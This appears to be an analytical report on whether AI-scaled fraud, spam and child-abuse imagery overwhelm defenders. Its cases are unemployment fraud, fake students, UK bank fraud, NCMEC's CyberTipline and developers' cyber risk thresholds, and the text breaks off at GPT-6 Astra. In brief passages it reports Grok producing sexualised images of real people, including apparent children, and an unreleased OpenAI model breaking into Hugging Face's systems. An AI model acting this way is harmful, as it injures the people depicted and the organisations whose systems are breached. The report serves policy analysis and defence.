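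States identified much less, reporting $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovering $1.2 billion, according to GAO. Even if the true total was only $100 billion, they found about 5% of the fraud and recovered about 1%. By early 2023 the Labor Department's inspector general was still opening more than 100 investigations a week, GAO reported. Investigators could do little about most of the money once it had been paid out.

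Only some of these losses count as saturation. If a scheme accepts applicants' word, officials have nothing to check a claim against, however much time they have, so the fraud would have succeeded without any queue. Overload caused the loss only if the office could have exposed the claim, for instance with a wage record showing that the applicant never had the job, but nobody checked in time.

GAO's estimate combines both kinds of loss. GAO had earlier estimated more than $60 billion in fraud by applying the lower bound of the fraud rate in the regular unemployment scheme to the whole period's spending. The true rate in that scheme may have been much higher, so the looser emergency schemes may not account for the difference between the two estimates. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to know how the fraud rate changed in a scheme that kept the same rules while its claims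 surged.

The two causes also affected each other. Governments probably relaxed the checks partly because they expected that offices couldn't otherwise pay people quickly. In the example above, relaxing the checks corresponds to paying the 720 claims. A backlog statistic wouldn't show the harm, because the office clears its queue by lowering its standard.

Most of this fraud came before ChatGPT, and fraudsters needed only stolen identities and an online form. AI could reduce the work of filing such claims, but a scheme that accepts unsupported claims is already easy to defraud.

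### Fake students at California's community colleges

Scammers also enrol as students to collect financial aid. This fraud increased at California's 116 community colleges after classes moved online in the pandemic. The state suspected about 20% of applicants of fraud in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025, according to LAist's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026), first published by CalMatters. *Chancellor Martinez and Dr. Kim on Combatting Fraudulent Enrollment*, from the college district RSCCD, reports 1.2 million fake applications in 2024.

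Colleges caught most of the scammers before they could apply for aid. CalMatters (2025) reported that those who got through stole more than $10 million in federal aid in the 12 months to April 2025, over twice as much as in the previous year. If the number of genuine applicants stayed the same, the rise in the share of applications that were fake, from 25% to 34%, means about 55% more fake applications. Losses therefore seem to have grown faster than attempts, as they would if the colleges were overloaded.

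Other explanations are just as plausible. Colleges may have become better at noticing and reporting thefts, and scammers may have become more convincing. One fake applicant in San Diego was hard to recognise even for someone who examined the case properly. The person appeared on a video call with a valid-looking ID that matched their face, and staff became suspicious because the person seemed to log in from Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next.

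The colleges then largely recovered. Reported thefts of federal aid fell from nearly $5.6 million in the first three months of 2025 to just under $1.5 million in spring 2026. The Los Rios district, around Sacramento, flagged 64% of its applications as suspicious in early 2025, even after the state had filtered them, but only 12% a year later. A Los Rios spokesperson partly credited better filtering by the state. About two-thirds of the colleges also use AI software from N2N to detect fake applications.

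The state considered charging applicants a fee of up to $10. A $10 fee on 1.2 million fake applications would have cost the scammers $12 million, roughly what they stole in a year. But ABC7 News's *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* reports that 31.4% of applications in 2024 were fraudulent, which implies about 2.6 million genuine ones. Honest applicants would have paid $26 million to prevent about $10 million of theft. The state dropped the idea and instead required applicants to verify their identity from 11 August 2026, according to the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification*.

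Verification can also exclude honest people. A state audit of the colleges' response covers whether the anti-fraud tools could deny admission to legitimate students. Fake students also take class places from real ones, a harm not included in the figures for stolen aid.

It is unclear how much AI contributed. The fraud was already common in 2021, and the colleges' estimates don't separate applications made with AI from the rest.

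### British banks under a rising load

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) is unusually useful for testing the saturation claim, because the banking trade body publishes the value of the fraud that banks stopped as well as what criminals stole. Adding the two gives the value of attempted fraud on UK cards:

| Year | Attempted card fraud | Share stopped | Cases with a loss | Average loss |
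|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £1.63 billion | 62% | 2.75 million | £226 |
| 2023 | £1.57 billion | 65% | 2.69 million | £205 |
| 2024 | £1.78 billion | 67% | 3.41 million | £174 |
| 2025 | £1.93 billion | 69% | 3.78 million | £158 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the value of attempted fraud rose by 23%, while losses rose by only 8%. If defenders had been saturated, losses would have risen faster than attempts. Banks appear to have handled the extra load because software screens nearly all card payments, much as it screens email.

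The number of successful frauds is less reassuring, because it rose by 40% in the same two years. UK Finance says criminals have moved towards more frauds of lower value. A bank may reasonably let a suspicious £20 payment through, because stopping such payments would also annoy many honest customers, and criminals can exploit this by making many small payments. UK Finance doesn't count stopped attempts as cases, so the share of attempts that banks stop could have fallen by number even while it rose by value.

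The growth in cases has since reversed. In the first half of 2026, cases of unauthorised fraud, which is mostly card fraud, fell by 17% from a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Losses from authorised fraud, in which criminals persuade customers to send the money themselves, rose by 19% in 2025 and by another 22% in the first half of 2026. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says in a foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Confirmed cases across the industry rose by only 7%. If the nine are typical, banks or their customers stopped a larger share of scams than before, but the average successful scam took more money.

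Losses from fake invoices and from fraudsters posing as bosses or bank staff fell to their lowest in at least four years, although AI should make these frauds easier. The growth in losses came from investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams, which together took 35% more than in 2024. In these scams the money goes to the person the customer meant to pay, so checking that the name matches the account does not help, and a convinced customer tends to ignore warnings. More reviewers would not necessarily stop these payments. Some of the losses come from scams that began years earlier, because victims can take a long time to realise what has happened.

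### What the AI fraud figures count

In 2025, the FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Those complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and accounted for about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

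Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. Some may correspond for months with a chatbot posing as a lover and never suspect it, and others may blame AI for a scam that a person wrote. The total could be too high or too low, though it probably misses a lot of AI-written text.

In Britain, fraud reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to the City of London Police. Some of that increase may be because victims have heard more about AI. Even if the victims were right about AI in every case, £9.6 million is less than 1% of the £1.28 billion that UK Finance's members recorded as stolen in 2025.

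Another British count, of cases that organisations file with the National Fraud Database, reached a record for the first half of a year in 2026, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*. It rose while UK Finance's count of unauthorised cases fell, so "fraud cases" can go up or down depending on who is counting. The main figures measure the following:

| Figure | What it measures |
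|---|---|
| FBI, $893 million | Losses reported by victims who mentioned AI |
| City of London Police, £9.6 million | Losses reported by victims who identified AI as a factor |
| UK Finance, £1.28 billion | Confirmed losses, with or without AI |
| UK Finance, £1.68 billion | Attempted unauthorised fraud that banks stopped in 2025 |
| BioCatch, 62% rise | Scam attempts at nine institutions |
| National Fraud Database, over 220,000 | Cases filed in the first half of 2026 |

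None of these is a forecast, and none gives volume uplift, since nobody knows how many of the frauds would have happened without AI.

### When banks report everything

Banks also have to watch for money laundering, and they can overload the government by reporting too many transactions. US banks send reports of suspicious transactions to FinCEN, a federal agency, which passes them to investigators. A bank can be fined for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006, published in a journal in 2011) models the effect of setting these fines too high.

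In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. It can't convey how suspicious it is, so investigators learn only whether it filed. A bank with a weak suspicion will report anyway if

(chance of laundering) × (chance that the government discovers it) × (fine) > cost of a report.

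Suppose 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal marks 180 transactions as suspicious, half of them correctly. Of the other 820, ten are laundering, or about 1.2%. Suppose also that monitoring costs $20 a transaction and a report costs $100. The government uncovers the truth about 82% of reported transactions and 2% of unreported ones in this example.

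With these numbers, a fine below about $21,000 is too small to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Between $21,000 and $410,000, the bank monitors and reports only the 180 suspicious transactions, and the government catches about 74 of the 100 launderers. Above $410,000, the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. The share of reports that involve laundering falls from 50% to 10%, the same as if investigators picked transactions at random. Because each investigation is less likely to succeed, the government in the model also puts less effort into it, and catches only about 16 launderers.

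The limit falls if the government investigates more. If it uncovered 4% of unreported laundering instead of 2%, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $205,000. Takáts argues that fines should go down when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating more. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States increased both fines and investigations.

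American data from that period fit the model. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the activity was suspicious. But these are national totals, and prosecutions might have fallen for other reasons, such as a shift towards terrorism cases.

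Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which some pressure on banks is useful and only too much is harmful. Italian banks may have been below the harmful level.

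Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks with good records, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of a report and raise the limit from $410,000 to $820,000. Banks could also attach their own risk scores, which would let investigators choose a threshold, but Takáts assumes that a short report can't convey this information and that nobody could verify it later.

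AI could make the problem worse by writing the reports. Takáts warned that technology might lead to excessive reporting by making reports cheaper. If a report cost $1 instead of $100 and monitoring still cost $20, the bank would report everything at any fine above $4,100, but monitoring would be worthwhile only at a fine of at least $11,200. No fine would then produce useful reports unless AI also cut the cost of monitoring to about $7 or the government charged for reports.

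## Child-abuse reports and content moderation queues

Technology companies, like banks, tend to report too much when they are unsure. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of, and many think it safer to send a doubtful report than to withhold it. Police receive far more of these reports than they can investigate, and often can't tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger. By the end of 2025, AI had added much less to this load than early figures suggested.

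### From a platform to a detective

Companies send their reports to the CyberTipline, which the American nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. Shehan (2026), testifying to the Senate for NCMEC, called the CyberTipline the largest source of leads on child sexual exploitation for police in the United States and abroad.

A report usually begins when a platform's software flags a file or a conversation, or when a user complains. The platform sends what it knows about the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which tries to locate the user and passes the report to the police there. In the United States, the report often goes to one of 61 regional task forces, which investigates it, sends it to a local police force or closes it.

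The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of them, and about 77% concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. It marked more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning they contained too little information for police to act on or concerned a viral image that many people had already reported.

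The total number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse takes place. It was 36.2 million in 2023 and fell the next year, partly because Meta began to group copies of viral images into a single report, according to Meta (2026). Reports of online enticement and child sex trafficking rose because a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, made companies report these too. In 2025, enticement reports rose by 158% and trafficking reports by 323%.

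### Reports that look the same

For the Stanford Internet Observatory study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people at platforms, police forces, NCMEC and elsewhere. They found that officers were overwhelmed, but thought the main problem was triage. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one file. Investigating both may reveal nothing more behind the first and ongoing abuse behind the second, but detectives could not have known from the reports which one to investigate.

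A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, which allows 55 minutes for each over 230 eight-hour working days. Just finding out which police force has jurisdiction can take several subpoenas, and one officer described a full case as six months of work for a team. Between 5% and 7.6% of reports to the task forces lead to an arrest, depending on the estimate. These figures may understate the reports' value, since hundreds of reports can concern one offender.

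Officers choose cases partly by intuition, and many look for a name they know, such as that of a registered sex offender or a local teacher. But one investigation that began with a single uploaded image ended in five arrests, and an officer said many big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

Suppose a team gets 2,000 reports and has time to investigate 100. Of the 2,000, 100 would lead to a child in danger. If the team chooses at random, it will find about five of these children. If better information made half of its choices correct, it would find 50 with the same staff.

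Much of the information that platforms leave out is simple, such as the internet address from which the user uploaded the file or the time zone of the incident. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains that search law is also an obstacle. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC counts as part of the government under search law, so NCMEC stopped opening files bound for US police unless someone at the platform had viewed them first. In 2021, another appeals court ruled that police need a warrant to open files that no one at the platform has viewed.

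Platforms often let software report a known file automatically, to save time and to spare their staff from seeing it. This creates work for the police, because an officer may get a warrant and then find a meme that thousands of people shared in outrage or as a bad joke. NCMEC hesitates to give companies written advice on what to report, in case a court decides that the companies are searching on the government's behalf and throws out the evidence.

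When Grossman and colleagues did their interviews, platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and because of delays they had often deleted it by the time police asked for it. The REPORT Act, which became law two weeks after the study came out, extended the requirement to a year.

One former police officer told the researchers that when there were fewer reports, officers regularly investigated single images and had time to catch sophisticated offenders who had made one mistake. Many reports of single images now go uninvestigated because of volume. This is close to what the saturation claim predicts, since the tips are as good as before but the police no longer have time for them. However, the evidence comes from interviews, and the researchers could not count the children whom police missed. The overload also began before image generators were widely available.

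### What the AI figures count

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Its *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gives a count of 440,419 for the first half of 2025, up from 6,835 in the same period of 2024. Journalists and senators took these figures to mean a flood of AI-generated images.

Most of the reports came from Amazon, which scanned public images and videos before using them to train its AI models. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, a company spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The CyberTipline's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for different reasons. Pfefferkorn calculates in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year involved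 no AI-generated material.

Most of Amazon's reports turned out not to involve abuse material of any kind. By the end of 2025 the company had filed 1,098,047 reports about its training data. When people at Amazon reviewed them, they confirmed 4,376 and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives, which the company retracted. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page of statistics, had originally given a total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025. NCMEC now puts it at more than 400,000:

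| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a typed prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as in chats | over 3,000 |
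| AI involved, but the report doesn't explain how | over 200,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the 400,000 reports clearly concern someone who generated or possessed AI-made material, and about half are too vague to classify. A small category can still be important, and a failed attempt can be a valuable lead, because a user who uploads an abuse file has shown that they possess it.

The table could also miss many AI-generated images. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files labelled only about 11,000. But the staff's three-year total is less than 0.3% of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies sent NCMEC in 2025 alone. Grossman and colleagues had warned that a coming wave of unique AI-generated images would massively multiply the CyberTipline's problems. That wave had not arrived by the end of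 2025, unless staff failed to recognise most of the images.

A surge in AI-generated child-abuse images may be arriving now. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, or IWF (2026), found more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, it identified 6,310, compared with 4,512 in 2025. The monthly rate was therefore 2.8 times as high, though the counts also depend on how and where the foundation looked.

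### Unusable tips and late arrests

Amazon's million reports probably wasted little police time, because they included nothing about a suspect or a place and so gave detectives nothing to pursue. Police lose more time on tips that look usable but aren't.

*Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) summarises a letter in which NCMEC complained about several such companies. Only 4% of the reports from Grindr, a dating app, gave any location in 2025, down from 35% the year before. TikTok and Discord routinely reported content that had nothing to do with children. More than 80% of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on were not actionable, though officers may be more likely to comment on a bad report than a good one.

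The Washington Times (2026) reports that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports contained too little information to open an investigation. In *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*, Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) report that, at the trial, state officials called many of Meta's tips "trash" and the company's head of child safety policy blamed federal reporting law.

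A sorting mistake also added to the load. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a low-priority category for some sexualised conversations, so that these reports would not go straight to the task forces. A coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway. Meta says it discovered the error in January 2026 and that fixing it cut reports to the task forces by about 45%, not counting reports of abuse images and videos. Meta gave this figure while defending itself against NCMEC's criticism.

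Police in other countries also receive many reports they can't use. Germany's federal criminal police (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, but only 106,353 of them, or 52%, described something that could be a crime under German law, according to the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025).

In England and Wales, the National Crime Agency referred 20,704 cases of online child sexual abuse to police forces in 2024, up 66% from 12,469 in 2023, according to Police Professional's *Forces struggling to keep pace with rising online child sexual abuse*. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that demand consistently exceeded resources and that some investigators had up to 54 active cases.

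An earlier inspection found that some forces took up to 18 months to make an arrest after learning that children were at risk. HMICFRS's *Police response to online child sexual exploitation leaving children at risk* also says that officers generally dealt well with very high-risk cases. Triage therefore seems to protect children whose danger is obvious from the start, while others wait. Waiting can cause severe harm because the suspect may still have access to a child. But neither inspection measured whether delays or harm grew faster than referrals.

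### How hash matching recognises a copy

NCMEC would be far more overloaded if its staff had to look at every file. Hash matching, which resembles the fingerprinting in spam filters, spares them much of this work. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Some kinds of hash change completely if anyone alters the file at all. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses an image, so software can match two images whose hashes differ in only a few places.

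NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, the list had more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. The same files are often reported repeatedly. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over 20 years. Of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies submitted in 2025, only 21.2 million were unique, so recognising copies can save staff from looking at more than 60% of the submitted files.

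The spread of a terrorist's video severely tested this method in 2019. On 15 March, a gunman broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. The company's automatic systems did not detect the broadcast, and Facebook acted only after the police contacted it. Once it had hashed the video, it could block copies. It reported removing about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload.

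The other 300,000 were online for at least a short time. People had cropped the video, filmed it off a screen or edited it in other ways, and Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. That is still an average of nearly 1,900 copies per version, so a decision about one version could cover many uploads.

Loosening the matching threshold catches more altered copies but also causes more false matches. Amazon chose a loose threshold to avoid missing anything, and says it scanned billions of files. If it scanned two billion, it wrongly flagged only about one file in 1,800. But genuine abuse material was so rare in the data that only one report in 250 was correct, which is an example of Axelsson's base-rate problem.

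### Why new images escape it

A hash list covers only files that somebody has already reviewed, so a newly generated image matches nothing on it. Once an analyst has reviewed the image, software can recognise later copies. But a person who uses an image generator never has to send the same image twice, so analysts have to review each one, as with phishing emails that no longer resemble one another.

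Each review may also take longer because the analyst has to decide whether the child is real. If the analyst is wrong, police may search for a child who does not exist or fail to search for one who does. Offenders also use AI to alter pictures of real victims, so an image can be partly generated and still be evidence about a real child.

Even checks before publication can fail. San Francisco's city attorney accused Meta of repeatedly approving paid advertisements that contained apparent AI-generated abuse material (Chiu, 2026, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). If the accusation is correct, Meta could have examined each advertisement before publishing it. Its checks may have failed to recognise new material, in which case adding reviewers to a later queue would not have solved the problem.

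### Automatic decisions and appeals

Child-abuse reports are a small part of what platforms moderate. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a post and to file the explanation in a public database. Each entry records whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision. Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied 156 million entries from the first two months and found that software did both in most cases. X, formerly Twitter, was an exception and reported that it used no automation.

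A high automated share could mean that a platform is coping easily or that it has given up on human review. The database covers only posts that platforms acted against, so it can't be used to calculate the share of harmful posts that nobody examined, which is the figure that matters most for saturation.

Appeals reveal some of the mistakes, but people often misread the figures. Suppose software removes 100 million posts, users appeal one million of the removals, and the platform reverses 300,000. It has reversed 30% of the challenged removals but only 0.3% of all removals. The true error rate could be well above 0.3%, because many people don't bother to appeal, but it is probably well below 30%, because people with a good case are more likely to try. A platform could estimate its error rates by having careful reviewers check a random sample of removals and a second sample of posts it left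 up.

### Grok and the 48-hour deadline

Around the start of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI, would turn photographs of real people into sexualised images on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

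Three million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute. If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, 32 reviewers working at any one time could look at them all, which a large company could manage. But review after publication would have come too late for many of the people in the pictures, and X could prevent the images from being generated. On 9 January, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and a few days later it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

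Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours if the person it shows makes a valid request and did not consent to its publication. The law covers AI-generated images as well as real ones. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which hash matching can find with little computation.

In 2025, NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about images and videos of children, and the platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material. Amazon acted on notices from hotlines in an average of 1.2 days, but it received only 676.

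A fixed deadline makes an overloaded queue more dangerous. In the queue model from the start, the chance that a request takes longer than *t* days is

e^(−(*c* − *a*)*t*).

For a team that can judge 100 requests a day, the deadline works out as follows:

| Requests a day | Share that miss the 48-hour deadline |
|---|---|
| 95 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 98 | 2% |
| 99 | 14% |
| 120 | nearly all, once the backlog passes 200 |

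At 120 requests a day, the backlog passes 200 after ten days. The team could meet the deadline by removing everything without looking. The Act encourages this, because a platform can be penalised for leaving an image up but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith. As with banks that report every transaction, the safe choice for the company is to stop assessing requests. Someone could then use a false request to suppress a lawful photograph, such as an embarrassing one of a politician, and AI makes it easy to write thousands of these requests.

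NCMEC runs a separate service for minors, also called Take It Down, which avoids some of this work. It creates a hash of the image that participating platforms can use to find and remove copies. In 2025 people used it to request help with more than 273,000 images and videos.

### Better forms, classifiers and limits on generators

Pfefferkorn proposes a form with separate options for training data, text prompts, uploaded files and generated images. NCMEC replied that it had begun to modernise the system, which would take several years, but that a form's usefulness depends on what companies choose to enter. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash.

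Political pressure worked faster. After Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026, NCMEC wrote in August that all of them had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people confirm what its software finds on the public web before reporting it. Grindr resent about 7,000 old reports with location data and promised to do the same for another 54,000. Grossman and colleagues' findings support these changes, though NCMEC has yet to show how many more children police have reached as a result.

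Classifiers are the main option for images that aren't on any hash list. They estimate how likely an image or conversation is to involve abuse, so they can flag new material. They also make mistakes that hash matching doesn't, and police may be unable to use even their correct results without supporting evidence. Meta, for example, uses a classifier to detect children who claim to be adults. Officers complained that its reports did not explain why the company thought a user was a child, so they could not persuade a judge to let them request the user's records. Meta now includes the user's profile text and at least 30 messages from the conversation.

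Stopping an image before anyone generates it saves work for everyone who would otherwise have to handle it. Developers can remove abuse material from training data, refuse requests and report the users who make them. xAI now includes the user's prompt in its reports where one exists, which should help police distinguish a deliberate attempt from an accident. These measures depend on the developer controlling the model. Someone who downloads an image generator and runs it at home can remove its safeguards, and no company sees the prompt. The first chance to catch an image made this way comes when its maker shares it, and by then only a classifier or a person can recognise it.

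## How AI developers' risk thresholds and tests treat volume

Developers can limit misuse most easily before they release a model, when they test what it can do and decide which safeguards it needs. The largest American companies publish the rules they use for this. OpenAI's cyber threshold mentions the volume of attacks, but the company has already treated several models as having reached that threshold. None of the rules below sets a threshold for fraud, spam or child-abuse images, and the tests mostly measure whether a model can break into something.

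### What counts as a dangerous cyber capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. It rates a model High if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them. OpenAI's stated worry that this would scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks" is very close to the volume view.

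The higher threshold, Critical, depends on new abilities. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one cyber threshold. A model reaches it by giving enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is harm multiplied by probability, so many small attacks could in principle count as much as one large one. For example, 10,000 extra attacks that cost $1 million each would add $10 billion of expected harm, the same as a 10% chance of one $100 billion attack. But the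 words "high impact" seem to rule out most routine attacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework that it published to comply with California law.

| Threshold | Key words | What it mainly depends on |
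|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Greater scale |
| OpenAI, Critical | Unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or "novel strategies" | New ability |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Amount of harm |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in this policy | |

None of these thresholds includes lower cost, but OpenAI does consider it when deciding which dangers to track. One of its criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts a familiar harm as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, for a different kind of attacker or at a lower cost.

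Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the revision will combine safeguards for training and release, but does not mention the volume of attacks. In September OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical.

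### After High, no further step for volume

OpenAI has sometimes described High in ways that have little to do with volume. In a December 2025 post on cyber resilience, it said High meant models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model that only helped criminals send convincing fake invoices to a million firms would not fit that description, though it might well remove a bottleneck.

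The framework's wording is also hard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High cyber threshold vague. It adds that AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work, and that this would already be frightening.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with American and European law, sorts cyber risks into three tiers. Tier 1 covers help with "known attack methodologies", including coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Tier 2 covers models that help small organisations scale up their attacks, but its examples also mention technical novelty and long, stealthy campaigns. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical.

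The FortiGate campaign is hard to place in these tiers. The attacker used known methods against many organisations, which seems to fit Tier 1. But AWS thought the operation would once have needed a much larger team, so AI had apparently removed a bottleneck, as in Tier 2. However, the attacker repeatedly failed against targets that had installed their updates, so the campaign doesn't show that AI could automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

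Since February 2026, OpenAI has released models that it treats as High. The next threshold above High depends on new abilities, so a model that doubles the number of routine attacks could get the same rating as one that multiplies it by 100. A defender with some spare capacity might cope with the doubling but not the hundredfold increase.

Google recently added a lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and models that might evade human oversight. None covers cyber attacks, although Google says it may add levels for other risks. A lower cyber level would be a natural place to consider routine attacks.

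### Fraud and spam

OpenAI's framework tracks severe harms, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $20.9 billion in reported losses in 2025, whether or not AI was involved. Those losses would have to grow almost tenfold to reach $200 billion. Even the estimated cost of pandemic unemployment fraud is below that amount.

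OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold, but it is no better suited to routine crime. The framework gives the example of a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". If criminals used a model to steal $1,000 from each of two million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

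Both OpenAI and Google also consider harmful manipulation. Google's threshold, which it calls exploratory, covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A chatbot that persuades lonely people to send their savings arguably does this, but it would also have to cause severe harm to meet the threshold. OpenAI concentrates on influence campaigns and elections, and considers monitoring after release a better remedy for this kind of risk than tests before release.

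The companies address fraud and spam through usage policies, training and account bans. Anthropic says its scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks and points to its Usage Policy for other concerns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor did. That result describes the model's behaviour when it recognises a harmful request, but many of the requests behind a large fraud look harmless. A polite payment reminder reads the same whether a supplier or a criminal asked for it.

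### What the usual tests measure

The simplest of the three common kinds of test is a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of puzzles in which the model has to break into an isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score is the share of puzzles it solves. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November.

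In the second kind, the model has to move through a simulated network of several machines, and evaluators record how far it gets. In the third, evaluators give the model real software and ask it to find a flaw or turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but their scores are hard to convert into a number of attacks. The result depends on how many attempts the evaluators allow. If a method works once in 1,000 tries, a test with ten tries will find it only 1% of the time, while an attacker who can make 5,000 independent tries will almost certainly succeed. Axios reports that OpenAI warned that models able to work alone for longer were making brute-force attacks easier.

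The result also depends on whether anyone is defending the target. A model can make 5,000 noisy attempts at no risk in a test without defenders, but a real company might lock the account after five. Noise also exposed the AI-driven attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026, so a test that ignores noise may overstate how successful an attacker would be.

The test may also understate the harm. Each of the 5,000 attempts could raise an alert that someone may have to assess. A model that never gets in scores zero, even though its attempts could have taken up an analyst's day.

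### GPT-6 Astra's scores

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for that rating.

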